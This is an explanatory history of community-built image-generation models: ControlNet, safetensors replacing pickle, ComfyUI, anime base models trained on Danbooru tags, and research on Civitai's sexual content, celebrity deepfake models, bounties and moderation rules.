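### ControlNet and the position of things in a picture

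A LoRA can teach a model what a character looks like, but it offers little help with posing the character, such as placing the left hand on a door handle. Poses are hard to describe precisely in words, and users often rewrote a prompt many times before they got the layout they wanted. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced a way for users to supply a second picture as a guide, such as a pencil sketch, a stick figure or a map of how far away each object is.

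Their system, ControlNet, keeps the original model locked and makes a trainable copy of its first half. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has 25 blocks, and ControlNet copies 13 of them. The copy receives the guide picture, *c*, and feeds its results back into the original. For one block F with input *x* and locked weights Θ, the output is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here Θ_c stands for the copy's weights, and Z₁ and Z₂ are connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. Both layers output zero at first, so the model draws exactly what it would have drawn without ControlNet. During training, the layers' weights gradually move away from zero and the copy begins to affect the picture. This gradual start protects what the model learned from billions of pictures. The copy starts with the same knowledge, so it only has to learn how to use the guide.

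Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet to follow depth maps, using 200,000 pictures and one high-end consumer graphics card for five days. They compared it with the depth model Stability AI had released with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on more than 12 million pictures for thousands of GPU hours. Twelve people studied examples from both models and then tried to tell which had made each of 200 new pictures. They were right about 52% of the time, little better than guessing. Stability AI had offered depth control first, but ControlNet let people with much smaller budgets build other kinds of control.

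ControlNet also worked with models that users had already made. Because it leaves the structure of the base model unchanged, Zhang and colleagues could attach trained ControlNets to two community fine-tunes, Protogen and Comic Diffusion, without further training. Users could therefore add the new control to their favourite checkpoints. Comic Diffusion was by ogkalu, apparently the Ogbogu Kalu who had copied Mengert's style. The paper's account of earlier work also cites a guide to training hypernetworks that a user had posted on the web UI's discussion page.

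On 22 February 2023, the same month the ControlNet paper came out, Willison praised the extremely fine control the method offered. Rickard lists ControlNet among the techniques people used alongside the web UI, and says new research reached that interface almost instantly. A method published with working code could therefore reach hobbyists before any company turned it into a product.

### A file format that could not hide a program

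People were now downloading checkpoints and adapters from strangers, and most of the early files used pickle, the usual format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain both data and instructions for rebuilding it, and the computer follows those instructions when it opens the file. Someone could therefore hide code that steals passwords in a model for drawing a cartoon character.

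Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* repeats the standard advice never to open pickle data from untrusted sources, but model sharing depended on doing so. The page acknowledges that pickle was everywhere and agreeing on a replacement would take time. Meanwhile, users could choose files from people they trusted or check them with scanners such as Picklescan, which Matthieu Maitre started and Hugging Face later helped develop with Microsoft. A digital signature could confirm who had uploaded a file, but not that it was safe.

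Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face developed a different solution, a file format called safetensors. A safetensors file contains the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, but no code for the computer to run. The web UI added support for checkpoints in this format, and Replicate's LoRA service was saving its results in it by early 2023.

Hugging Face, Stability AI and the AI research group EleutherAI then commissioned a security audit of the safetensors library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) delivered the results on 3 May in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. The results allowed all three organisations to move towards making safetensors their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

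Users played a mostly indirect part: they did not invent the format, but their habit of trading files made the danger much more serious than it would have been among colleagues in one laboratory. Image hobbyists were only part of the demand, since people who shared language models faced the same risk. Hobbyists could also switch to the new format easily, because converting a file does not change the pictures the model makes.

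The move from pickle to safetensors is still incomplete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) warned that major AI frameworks still used pickle widely and that people downloading public models had little protection. But safetensors has since joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a major AI programming framework. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* quotes a supporter who calls it a "de facto standard" for distributing open-weight models.

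### ComfyUI and shared workflows

By 2023, a single picture could involve a checkpoint, several LoRAs, a ControlNet and a long negative prompt. The web UI put all these controls on one crowded page and largely fixed the order of operations. ComfyUI, which the programmer comfyanonymous published early that year, shows the process as a diagram of boxes, called nodes. Each node does one job, such as loading a checkpoint, encoding a prompt or removing noise. The user draws lines between the nodes to send the result of one to the next.

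Visual effects programs had used such diagrams for years, and comfyanonymous adapted the idea to image models. The diagrams let hobbyists reorder steps or insert new ones without rewriting the program. Hobbyists could also share a whole diagram instead of only the words of a prompt, so someone else could repeat the method and change one part of it.

Other programmers can add their own nodes. RunComfy's *Auto Negative Prompt* documents one that writes a negative prompt automatically. The user can supply words that should always appear in it, choose the base model, and set a number that makes the result repeatable. The node supplies the kind of stock phrases that hobbyists once copied from each other's posts. But custom nodes brought back some of the risk that safetensors had reduced, because a node is a program, and anyone who installs one has to trust its author.

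## Anime and adult-image communities build their own base models, 2022 to 2026

LoRAs and ControlNets add to a model that somebody else has trained. From 2022, fans of anime, cartoons and furry art (drawings of animals with human features) went further and retrained whole models on hundreds of thousands, and later millions, of drawings. Other users then made adapters for these models, as they had for Stable Diffusion. The retraining was possible because fans had already spent years labelling the drawings for another purpose.

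### How an image board's labels became a prompt language

Danbooru is a website that has collected anime-style pictures, mostly fan art, since 2005. According to Fanlore's *Danbooru*, its users tag each picture with the series, the characters, the artist and details of what it shows. The tags help people search. *Danbooru2021*, which documents a copy of the site for machine-learning researchers, counts more than 4.9 million pictures and 162 million tags, or about 33 per picture. Some tags are very precise, such as "bad_feet", which covers pictures in which the artist has accidentally drawn two left feet. Uploaders also rate each picture as safe, questionable or explicit.

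Programmers used this collection to train taggers, which are classifiers that estimate the probability that each tag they know fits a new picture and keep the tags that pass a threshold. One of the first, DeepDanbooru, learned the 7,112 most common tags. *Danbooru2021* suggested that taggers could in turn speed up the work of the board's volunteers. People who trained image models also used taggers to caption unlabelled pictures.

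Suppose a hobbyist has a drawing of a girl in a Santa costume who is winking and holding a gift box. A tagger might give "1girl" a probability of 0.99, "santa costume" 0.97, "one eye closed" 0.95 and "sword" 0.02. With a threshold of 0.35, it keeps the first three. The hobbyist adds any names the tagger missed, and the training program puts everything into a fixed order. CircleStone Labs' *Anima*, the documentation for an anime model released in 2026, has an example much like this one. Shortened, and with the names left out, it reads:

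safe, 1girl, [character], [series], [artist], smile, santa costume, gift box, one eye closed, white background

After training on many such captions, the model links each tag with what the pictures that carry it have in common. Users then type the same tags to get similar pictures. In a model trained only on tags, "winking" may work less well than "one eye closed", because Danbooru's volunteers use the second phrase.

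Newcomers therefore had to learn tags that others had invented for searching. The subscription service NovelAI replaced some of the stranger ones for its own models, so its customers type "peace sign" where Danbooru uses "v". But *Image Generation*, an unofficial guide to the service, warned that NovelAI's furry model needed tags from a different board, e621. In 2026, Raelina's *Raehoshi Anima* still referred users to Danbooru for accurate character tags.

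The tags also limit what a model can learn. *Illustrious* (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model could draw "stained glass" but struggled with "covering wound with left hand", because few pictures were labeled with such a specific action. "Doctor" was ambiguous because it is both a profession and a character's name. Danbooru also has far more pictures of female characters than male ones, and an early version of the model had trouble with the prompt "1boy, doctor".

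### The first anime models

| Model | Makers | Built on | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waifu Diffusion 1.3 (2022) | hakurei and collaborators | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 680,000 anime-style pictures |
| NovelAI Diffusion V1 (2022) | NovelAI | Stable Diffusion | Pictures from Danbooru |
| Pony Diffusion V6 XL (by spring 2024) | AstraliteHeart | SDXL | 2.6 million anime, cartoon, furry and pony pictures |
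| Illustrious 0.1 (2024) | Onoma AI | SDXL | 7.5 million pictures, mainly from Danbooru |
| NoobAI XL (2024) | Laxhar Lab | Illustrious 0.1 | All of Danbooru and e621 |
| Chroma (2025) | Lodestone Rock | FLUX.1-schnell | 5 million drawings, artworks and photographs |
| Anima (2026) | CircleStone Labs and Comfy Org | Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2 | Several million anime pictures and 800,000 other artworks |

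An early version of Waifu Diffusion was trained on 56,000 pictures from Danbooru, which a CLIP-based program had picked for their beauty, according to hakurei's *waifu-diffusion*. The sample prompt, "touhou hakurei_reimu 1girl solo portrait", is a list of Danbooru tags. Version 1.3 used twelve times as many pictures, hakurei reports in *Waifu Diffusion v1.3*.

NovelAI had more money and wanted pictures to accompany its customers' stories. In October 2022, it described several changes it had made to suit prompts written as tags. Stable Diffusion could process only 75 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and a long list of tags exceeds that limit. NovelAI split prompts into up to three blocks of 75 tokens, encoded each block separately and joined the results.

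Colours also tended to leak, so a request for the singer Hatsune Miku in a red dress often gave her red hair and eyes as well. NovelAI reduced this by using the output of the text encoder's second-to-last layer instead of its last.

NovelAI's third change was to group its training pictures by shape, so that it needed to crop very little. Stable Diffusion was trained on square pictures, and cropping a tall drawing to a square can remove a king's head while leaving "crown" in the caption.

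### Merging models by averaging their weights

When somebody leaked NovelAI's models that month, fans could use the results of this work without having the company's training data. They could also mix the leaked weights into other models. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, give the simplest method, a weighted average of the two models' weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

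θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

If λ is 0.75, and a weight is 0.2 in the first model and 0.6 in the second, the merged model gets 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The program repeats this for every weight. Merging needs no training pictures and can be done on a home computer.

The two models must have the same structure, and the method works best if both are fine-tunes of the same base. Each model's weights are then the base weights, θ_base, plus the changes its own training made, τ₁ or τ₂. Substituting these gives

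θ_new = θ_base + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

The merged model keeps the whole base and a weakened version of both sets of changes. If one model has learned anime faces and the other painterly light, and their changes affect mostly different weights, the merged model may show both. Where the changes push the same weights in opposite directions, they partly cancel out.

AUTOMATIC1111's web UI had a page for merging checkpoints, and *ScoreFusion* (2024) calls merging common among Stable Diffusion users. According to Akiba and colleagues, enthusiasts' merged models were for some time more popular than the original models or the fine-tunes.

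A merge can still fail if the models have diverged too far in training. Shah, Pokle and colleagues (2026), in *OptIMerge*, studied models for repairing blurred photographs and found that plain averaging often damaged the results badly. Separate training can put similar features in different parts of two networks, so averaging mixes features that do not correspond. Shah and colleagues also criticise the use of one λ for every layer. Hobbyists already vary it, and Noginowa, whose *ClearPalette ANIMA* (2026) merges five checkpoints and two adapters, refers users to a guide on setting different ratios for different blocks of the network.

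### Pony Diffusion's quality tags and missing artists

The first Pony Diffusion was a fine-tune of an early version of Waifu Diffusion. PromptLayer's *pony-diffusion* reports that the fine-tuning used about 80,000 pictures from Derpibooru, a board for fans of *My Little Pony*. For version 6, its maker, AstraliteHeart, selected 2.6 million pictures from about 10 million and trained the model for three months.

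AstraliteHeart wanted Pony Diffusion to distinguish good pictures from bad ones. Image boards let users vote, but *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion* explains that voters favour sexual pictures and certain characters regardless of quality. AstraliteHeart therefore personally rated about 20,000 pictures from 1 to 5 and trained a small model to predict these ratings from CLIP's description of each picture. The small model then rated the rest of the collection, and the best pictures got the tag "score_9" in their captions.

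AstraliteHeart made a late change to let users ask for "anything 80% good and up", but it went wrong. The best pictures received a series of tags, "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up" and so on down to 4, and the model learned to associate good pictures with the complete string instead of the individual tags. By the time AstraliteHeart noticed, training was more than half finished. Users of version 6 have had to paste all six tags into their prompts ever since.

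One person's taste thus became part of how many people asked for a good picture. The tags also outlasted the model. Anima's developers used Pony's newer rating model to label their training pictures, along with older terms such as "masterpiece". In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi objected that the score tags overpower an artist's style and bring back a "slop" look. CircleStone Labs lets users choose either system or neither, and advises against score tags with one version of Anima. Even so, Noginowa's recommended prompt for that October 2026 merge includes "score_9, score_8, score_7". The persistence of these tags resembles David's account of QWERTY, except that people can drop the tags easily and lose little by trying.

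AstraliteHeart's decision about artists did not last as well. *Pony Diffusion V6* states that its maker removed artists' names from the captions and let people opt out of the training data. *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* explains that the model is meant to foster creativity, "not to replicate the styles of others". AstraliteHeart acknowledged that this had disappointed many users, one of whom had made "exceptionally popular" style LoRAs to fill the gap. For version 7, AstraliteHeart planned to group similar styles under invented tags such as "anime_1", using artists' work as the starting point.

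Park and colleagues consider it unethical to hide the names of artists whose work is in the training data, since the model can still produce their styles but users no longer know whom to credit. They prefer to link each style openly with a name, which gives credit but also makes imitation easier. Kalu faced the same dilemma when he renamed his model of Hollie Mengert's style.

Most later model makers kept artists' names. According to the anonymous guide *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, the leaked data suggested that NovelAI's first model had left out artists' tags, but the company's November 2023 model included them. Anima's users put an @ sign before an artist's name, and CircleStone Labs warns that the name has a very weak effect without it. Users' demand for recognisable styles seems to have prevailed over Pony's rule.

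### From fine-tune to base model

The company Onoma AI followed with Illustrious in September 2024. Park and colleagues built it on SDXL and adopted NovelAI's method of arranging tags. They defined quality by how a picture ranked against comparable pictures on the board, so the tag "masterpiece" meant roughly the top 8%.

They also used tags to control sexual content. Training programs often omit some tags at random so that the model does not depend on all of them. But if an explicit picture appears without its explicit tags, the model learns that ordinary prompts can lead to such pictures. Park and colleagues never omitted those tags, and report that users could then prevent explicit results by leaving the tags out of the prompt or steering the model away from them. Stability AI had instead tried to keep such pictures out of Stable Diffusion 2. Labelling them protects people from unwanted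 nudity but does not stop users who want to generate it.

Laxhar Lab had a first version of NoobAI ready by 8 October. L_A_X says in *NoobAI-XL (NAI-XL)* that the model was trained on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Laxhar Lab's *NoobAI XL 0.77* names the early release of Illustrious as the starting point. The small group could build on Illustrious within weeks because Onoma AI, the company that made it, had published the weights, and the new pictures came with tags in the vocabulary Illustrious had been trained on.

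Fine-tuning on this scale can turn a model into a separate base model. Pony and Illustrious have SDXL's structure, so they can load an SDXL adapter, but training has changed their weights so much that the adapter may not work as intended. Users therefore made new adapters. AstraliteHeart's *pony-diffusion-v6* page on Hugging Face lists 48 adapters and 47 further fine-tunes, and xFutureTechx's *2025 Loras* lists Pony, Illustrious and NoobAI as base models alongside SDXL. Laxhar Lab was also training its own ControlNets, according to *noobai XL Vpred 1.0*. Civitai has a separate base-model category for Anima, where Noginowa published the October merge.

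These models also reached people outside the fandoms. Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *Pony Diffusion v6 XL* recommends Pony for humans and scenes, reporting that it draws them as well as any other model. Readers who followed that advice for unrelated work would have used prompts shaped by *My Little Pony* fans. ChenkinNoob team's *ChenkinNoob-XL-V0.5*, a 2026 successor to NoobAI, reports working with game developers' illustrators and adding 2.17 million pictures, including game concept art. This account is the makers' own publicity, but it describes the professional use one would expect if anime fans had been lead users.

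By 2026, some makers were moving away from SDXL. Anima's developers, who include the company behind ComfyUI, started from an Nvidia model, intending to use a different text encoder. They trained it on ordinary sentences as well as tags. They still supported the board's tags, although users could now write sentences instead. ComfyUI Wiki's *Anima* dates version 1.0 to July 2026 and lists two enlarged community versions from August.

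### Chroma and the restored anatomy

Black Forest Labs, which includes some of Stable Diffusion's creators, released the FLUX models in 2024. In *Chroma*, lodestones describes retraining FLUX.1-schnell, the most permissively licensed of them, to make it "fully uncensored" by "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". Chroma is therefore partly a response to what FLUX could not draw. lodestones does not say whether Black Forest Labs removed nudity on purpose, so Chroma is weaker evidence of a reaction to a deliberate filter than the revolt against Stable Diffusion 2 is.

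FLUX has 12 billion parameters, too many to train cheaply. lodestones found that 3.3 billion of them did little except supply the network with a single number, how far the denoising had progressed. Blanking the other information these parameters received barely changed the pictures. lodestones replaced them with a part of 250 million parameters, which took a day on a home graphics card and cut the model to 8.9 billion.

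The training had used more than 6,000 hours of H100 time when lodestones appealed for donations. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would be about $18,000, a small fraction of what the original Stable Diffusion cost to train. Such projects were expensive for a hobbyist but possible for a small group with donors. In *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones thanks an anonymous donor for funding the main training and the company Fictional.ai for its support. The finished model has no safety filter, and lodestones tells users they are responsible for what they make.

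### Sexual images, fan art and volunteer labour

People often credit demand for pornography with driving these models, and some evidence supports them. AstraliteHeart, who made Pony, used roughly equal numbers of safe, questionable and explicit pictures, whereas only about 10% of Danbooru's pictures were explicit. Chroma's maker advertised the lack of censorship in the model's title. But AstraliteHeart also wrote that some uses of Pony's version 6 "diverge from my initial vision", and later said that over half its data had been safe for work. The two descriptions of the data agree only if some "questionable" pictures count as safe.

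But about 77% of Danbooru's pictures were rated safe, and volunteers had labelled characters, clothes and poses as carefully as sexual acts. Demand for photographic pornography is hardly smaller than demand for drawn pornography, yet most of the community models that became base models began with tagged drawings. This suggests the supply of good labels mattered at least as much as sexual demand. The two factors are hard to separate, however, because "breasts" is one of Danbooru's ten most common tags.

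Fans also wanted to draw the same character repeatedly, which general models did badly. Character.ai, a company whose users chat with fictional characters, had the same need in 2026. According to *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026), the company retrained the open model Qwen-Image because no general model could keep characters recognisable from scene to scene quickly and cheaply enough. It did not build on Pony or Illustrious, so its work is evidence that the fans' need became widespread, but not that their methods did.

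Nobody has measured what people generate with these models on their own computers. The training data and the makers' statements suggest that demand for sexual images helps explain why Pony included so much explicit material and why Chroma exists. It explains much less about NovelAI's work on long prompts and cropping, or why fans could train such capable models with so few resources.

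## Civitai and the norms of model sharing, November 2022 to early 2025

Many people who generated images at home downloaded models from Civitai and posted their pictures there. The site opened in November 2022 as a place to share checkpoints and adapters, and a year later it had about 10 million visitors a month. Its design influenced which models newcomers saw first, and much of the research on what hobbyists made draws on its public pages.

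### How visitors found a model

Hugging Face already hosted many of the same models, but some users complained that they could not see what a model's images looked like on the site. Civitai filled its pages with large sample images. Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), a study of how hosts police AI models, quotes a Reddit user who wrote, "You can see instantly at a glance what models are what on Civitai."

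An image's page could list the prompt, settings, checkpoint and adapters used to make it, so a visitor who liked the picture could download the same files and try to make something similar. Showing models through images helped those whose effect was obvious in a small picture, such as an adapter for a striking face, more than those whose effect was hard to see, such as an adapter that made a checkpoint follow long prompts more accurately. *Customization under Fire* (2026), a study of security on these sites, notes that users typically choose adapters by their sample images, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect the files.

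The site also displayed each model's downloads, likes and comments. Wagner and Cetinic list the 30 most downloaded adapters as of January 2025 and stress how many were sexual. About six were plainly for explicit pictures, including one whose name referred to making clothed people appear naked. But ten were ready-made negative prompts for avoiding badly drawn hands and other faults, including the most downloaded adapter, EasyNegative, with 594,253 downloads.

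Uploaders tagged about half the models "character", about a third "anime" and 29% "woman". Of the models tagged "woman", 21% were also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of adapters tagged "man". Even adapters for art styles often had tags such as "female". Civitai did not say how tags affected a model's visibility, but Wagner and Cetinic think uploaders added popular tags to reach more people, in which case the tags partly reflect what uploaders expected to attract attention.

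Civitai's leaderboards ranked people who made models, and one was for makers of celebrity models. In autumn 2023, Civitai also introduced a virtual currency called Buzz, which cost a dollar per thousand. Users could spend it on tips for other users, on rewards called bounties, or on training a LoRA on Civitai's equipment, according to Salad, a company that sold Buzz. They could also earn it. *Buzz spend analysis*, a user's request on Civitai's feedback board, listed bounties, tips and early access among the sources of income. Makers of popular models therefore earned Buzz that they could use to train more.

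People without a suitable graphics card could generate images on the site. Users voted on which models to feature in that generator, which gave already popular models a further advantage. The chosen models became available to visitors who would never have downloaded a file.

### What people posted

Wagner and Cetinic collected information on 40,630,560 images and 231,252 models. Civitai rated each image PG, PG-13, R, X or XXX, loosely following American film ratings, and the researchers counted everything above PG as NSFW. By this measure, the NSFW share of posted images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

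The share had passed half by February 2023 and stayed close to that level until the autumn. Most of the increase came between December 2023, when the share was 56%, and July 2024, when it reached 81% and levelled off. The monthly number of PG images grew about 72-fold over the two years, to 1.13 million, while the number of images with higher ratings grew about 400-fold.

The result depends heavily on how NSFW is defined. PG-13 includes revealing clothes and light gore, which many people would not call NSFW. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source-AI-Generated Images*, used tags instead of ratings. They collected 2,740,149 images and 87,042 models published by mid-December 2023, used ChatGPT to sort the 500 most common image tags and the 500 most common model tags into themes, and corrected the results by hand. They found NSFW tags on 72% of the images, while Wagner and Cetinic's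 monthly figures give about 53% for almost the same period. A third study, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer's *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), examined requests for bounties and used a stricter threshold.

| Study | What it counted | What made something NSFW | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and Cetinic | Images, November 2022 to December 2024 | A rating of PG-13 or higher | 76% |
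| Wei and colleagues | Images, to December 2023 | Sexual or similar tags | 72% |
| Wei and colleagues | Models, to December 2023 | Sexual or similar tags | 17% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Bounties, October 2023 to January 2025 | An example image rated R or higher, or an explicit request | 48% |

Civitai's founder, Justin Maier, argued that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. When that article appeared in December 2023, the figure for newly posted images was 56%. Maier may have been counting models rather than images, in which case his claim was close to what Wei and colleagues found. Of the NSFW images they studied, 37% came from asking a model with no explicit purpose for NSFW content.

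Wagner and Cetinic also used a classifier called MiVOLO to estimate the age and gender of people in about 40,000 of the images. They found 6.24 female figures for every male one. The estimated age averaged about 24 for women and about 31 for men. Of the images of women, 85% were rated above PG, compared with 74% of those of men.

The researchers warn that both classifiers behind these figures are biased. Civitai's ratings came from Amazon's image-recognition service, other unnamed classifiers and human reviewers. Image classifiers of this kind wrongly mark pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, which could account for some of the gap between 85% and 74%. MiVOLO recognises only two genders, may be less accurate for people with darker skin, and had to judge cartoon characters, whose ages are hard to estimate. These errors are unlikely to explain a ratio of six to one.

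Popular checkpoints contributed to the imbalance. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded with the single words "woman" and "man", starting from the same random noise. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL showed the same tendency, but less strongly. The test was small, but it suggests that popular models could produce sexual pictures even when users had not asked for them.

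### Where the training captions came from

The anime community's tags also spread to models unrelated to anime. Some adapter files record the captions used in training. Wagner and Cetinic looked for these records in the 40,000 most downloaded models and identified the captioning system for about 11,000. Of these, more than 70% matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, a program that writes longer descriptions. Even among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags.

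About half the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and about 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors. An automatic tagger may have added some of these tags, so a single tag does not prove what a model was made for. But the model still learned from it, so the way a Danbooru volunteer described a drawing could affect photographic images that other people generated years later.

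The 70% figure may not apply to models whose captions are missing. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of 63,288 adapters on one large site, found detailed training records in fewer than a quarter of them, and all of those records came from a single training program. Some popular training programs had built-in Danbooru taggers. If those programs were also more likely to save captions, the tags would be more common among the traceable models than among models overall.

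### Why public posts do not measure use

Users chose which pictures to post and probably favoured those they expected others to like. Civitai prohibited explicit pictures of real people, so users who made them had good reason not to post them there. Public posts could therefore exaggerate how common some uses were and hide others.

If a counter on Civitai was right, most pictures made on the site never appeared in its galleries. On 5 December 2023, the counter showed that Civitai had applied a new safety add-on to more than 1.4 million generated images, all from prompts with mature themes. Users posted 661,746 images of every kind in all of that month. The counter also left out everything people made at home.

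The same is probably true of adapters. *Customization under Fire* cites a case study by Runpod, which rents out computing power, in which Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month. Wagner and Cetinic found only 221,304 published adapters of all kinds after more than two years. Runpod published its figure as publicity, but even if it is several times too high, most users who trained an adapter on the site kept it to themselves.

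### Models of real people

By mid-December 2023, Civitai had flagged 13,516 of the models in Wei and colleagues' collection, or 15.5%, as depicting real people. Just over a year later, Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 such adapters, or 15.27% of all adapters.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied these models. They first collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". They then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, excluded the least used, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Finally, they read the sites' rules and looked at how much effort a new model required. For ethical reasons they did not generate any pictures, so their evidence consists of names, descriptions and download counts.

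A search of Civitai using the "Celebrity" tag found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The models came from 2,804 users, almost half of whom had uploaded only one, though one user had uploaded 975. Makers reported needing as few as 20 pictures of a person, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes.

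Of the models labelled by hand, 2,083 reproduced real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Fewer than 200 of the real-person models were on Hugging Face. Real-person models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion group but 29% of the Flux group. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December about 44% of the new Flux adapters in the sample reproduced a real person.

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump partly to Flux's better pictures and partly to cheaper fine-tuning. Better pictures are the more convincing explanation, because cheap fine-tuning was already common. More than four-fifths of the models Wei and colleagues collected in 2023 were LoRAs or close variants.

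None of these studies could measure how many sexual deepfakes people made. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2% had "nude", perhaps because the rules discouraged uploaders from advertising models for making sexual deepfakes. Wei and colleagues found an average of 11 posted images for each real-person model, compared with 28 for other models. People may have used the real-person models less or avoided posting the results.

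### The bounty market

A bounty let a user request a model or picture and offer Buzz for the best entry. When Civitai introduced the feature in autumn 2023, most requests involving real people were for female celebrities and influencers, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. Michele Alves, an influencer who found a bounty for her likeness, said she did not know what she could do about it.

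Ghosh and colleagues later examined 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. More than 60% asked for LoRAs, which the requester could reuse, and about 30% asked for finished images. The share of NSFW requests rose over time and passed half in September 2024. Fictional characters were the next largest category, at 30%.

The researchers confirmed 323 requests for real people's likenesses, about 7% of the total, and 289 of these were for likenesses of women. Only 24 of the 323 counted as NSFW, but a model made for an innocent request could still produce explicit pictures. When other users questioned one request, its poster said the pictures showed his wife. The site had no reliable way to check that she had agreed, and she had no reliable way to confirm it to the site.

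Civitai was supposed to attach a notice to these requests saying that only "work-safe" and non-commercial pictures were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the ordinary requests for real people but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but some were still on its site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper.

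Bounty payments were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW bounties and $5.30 for others. They totaled about $27,300 over the period, which is a minimum because some requesters arranged extra payments in the comments. Tips were even smaller. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that the "Celebrity" models received about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model.

### Did the site's rewards change what people made?

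The four studies agree that sexual material was widespread, that the people copied were overwhelmingly women, and that most of the models that copied them were small adapters. Explicit content was also associated with popularity. Wei and colleagues found that NSFW models had 3.3 times as many downloads and nearly twice as much in tips as other models, and that people who shared several NSFW or real-person models tended to have more followers.

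Wagner and Cetinic argue that such rewards helped create a cycle in which explicit material won attention, which encouraged more of it. Their monthly figures support this only in part. After Civitai introduced Buzz, the NSFW share of images rose from 55% in October 2023 to 81% in July 2024. But the sharpest rise, from 12% in November 2022 to 51% in February 2023, came before Buzz existed. Pony Diffusion V6, available by spring 2024, may also explain some of the later increase. One user wrote that "having NSFW content made Civitai unique," and people who wanted explicit images had reason to gather there because most hosted services would not generate them.

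The rewards explain much less about real-person models. These models made up about 15% of the collection in December 2023, two months after bounties began, and about 15% in January 2025. Bounties can have produced only a small fraction of them, since users posted 323 requests for such models in a period when they published about 20,000. Civitai probably contributed more by making these models easy to find and treating them as a normal category, with their own tag and leaderboard.

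None of the studies can separate the effect of the site's design from what its users already wanted. That would require a comparison, such as with a similar site that has no rewards, or between the periods before and after a sudden change in rewards. *Monet* (2026), a study of harmful models on several sites, criticises earlier research for concentrating on single platforms.

### Rules written after complaints

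At first Civitai had almost no rules. When Reddit users asked in early 2023 about its legal responsibilities, the staff said they had copied their terms of service from standard hosting terms and that "none of us are lawyers". Some pressure for change came from other hobbyists. One complained on the main Stable Diffusion forum that the site was "overrun by horny teenage boys" and hosted questionable models of girls who looked underage.

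Civitai was openly hostile to at least one artist. In December 2022, an illustrator known as SamDoesArts objected to a model of his style, and other users made more such models. Civitai emailed him about a contest called "Battle of the Sams", in which people would vote on the best imitation. First prize was a print from his own shop. Civitai's staff later said they had meant what they wrote but wanted to "further the conversation". Ogbogu Kalu, by contrast, had at least renamed his model of Hollie Mengert's style.

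In mid-2023 the company published much longer rules, possibly with investors in mind. Gorwa and Veale note that these rules banned images of sexual violence and child abuse, including sexualised cartoons of minors. The rules also banned "suggestive" pictures of real people, whose clothing had to be suitable for a conservative high school. Users complained as models and images disappeared. One user spent an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked, in case those were removed too.

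Civitai's rule on real people covered the pictures shown on the site but not the models that made them. In August 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* showed that users could combine a permitted model of a celebrity with a permitted pornographic model to make pictures the rules prohibited. That November, Civitai extended its content rules to all images generated on the site, including those never posted, but it could not do the same for images people made at home.

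The biggest disruption came from OctoML, the company whose service ran Civitai's image generator. On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published leaked messages in which OctoML staff said that some of the generated images "could be categorized as child pornography". Within days, OctoML introduced a filter that blocked even the prompt "woman nude", and then stopped working with Civitai.

Civitai introduced two safeguards of its own on the day the investigation appeared. The first blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual words. It worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus, but 404 Media could still make sexual images of other celebrities. The second was the safety add-on, an embedding that Civitai automatically applied to prompts with mature themes to steer the model away from drawing children. Hobbyists had used the same kind of small file to share negative prompts.

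Civitai had run its generator without these safeguards until the story came out, which is strong evidence that outside reporting changed the rules. But the company tried to resist OctoML's filter. It told users to complain to OctoML and said it wanted a provider that believed in "the open source way". By that Saturday it had found a possible replacement. In April 2024, it introduced Vault, private storage that let members keep their copies of models after Civitai deleted them from the site.

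### How Civitai defended its rules

Civitai said that "everyone has the right to their own likeness" and that it did not condone depicting people in ways they had not agreed to. Anyone could ask it to remove a model of themselves. The policy's weakness was that people had to find out that such a model existed, while the uploader did not have to show that they had consented. Many users saw celebrity models as a kind of fan art, and a model of an actor can produce harmless pictures.

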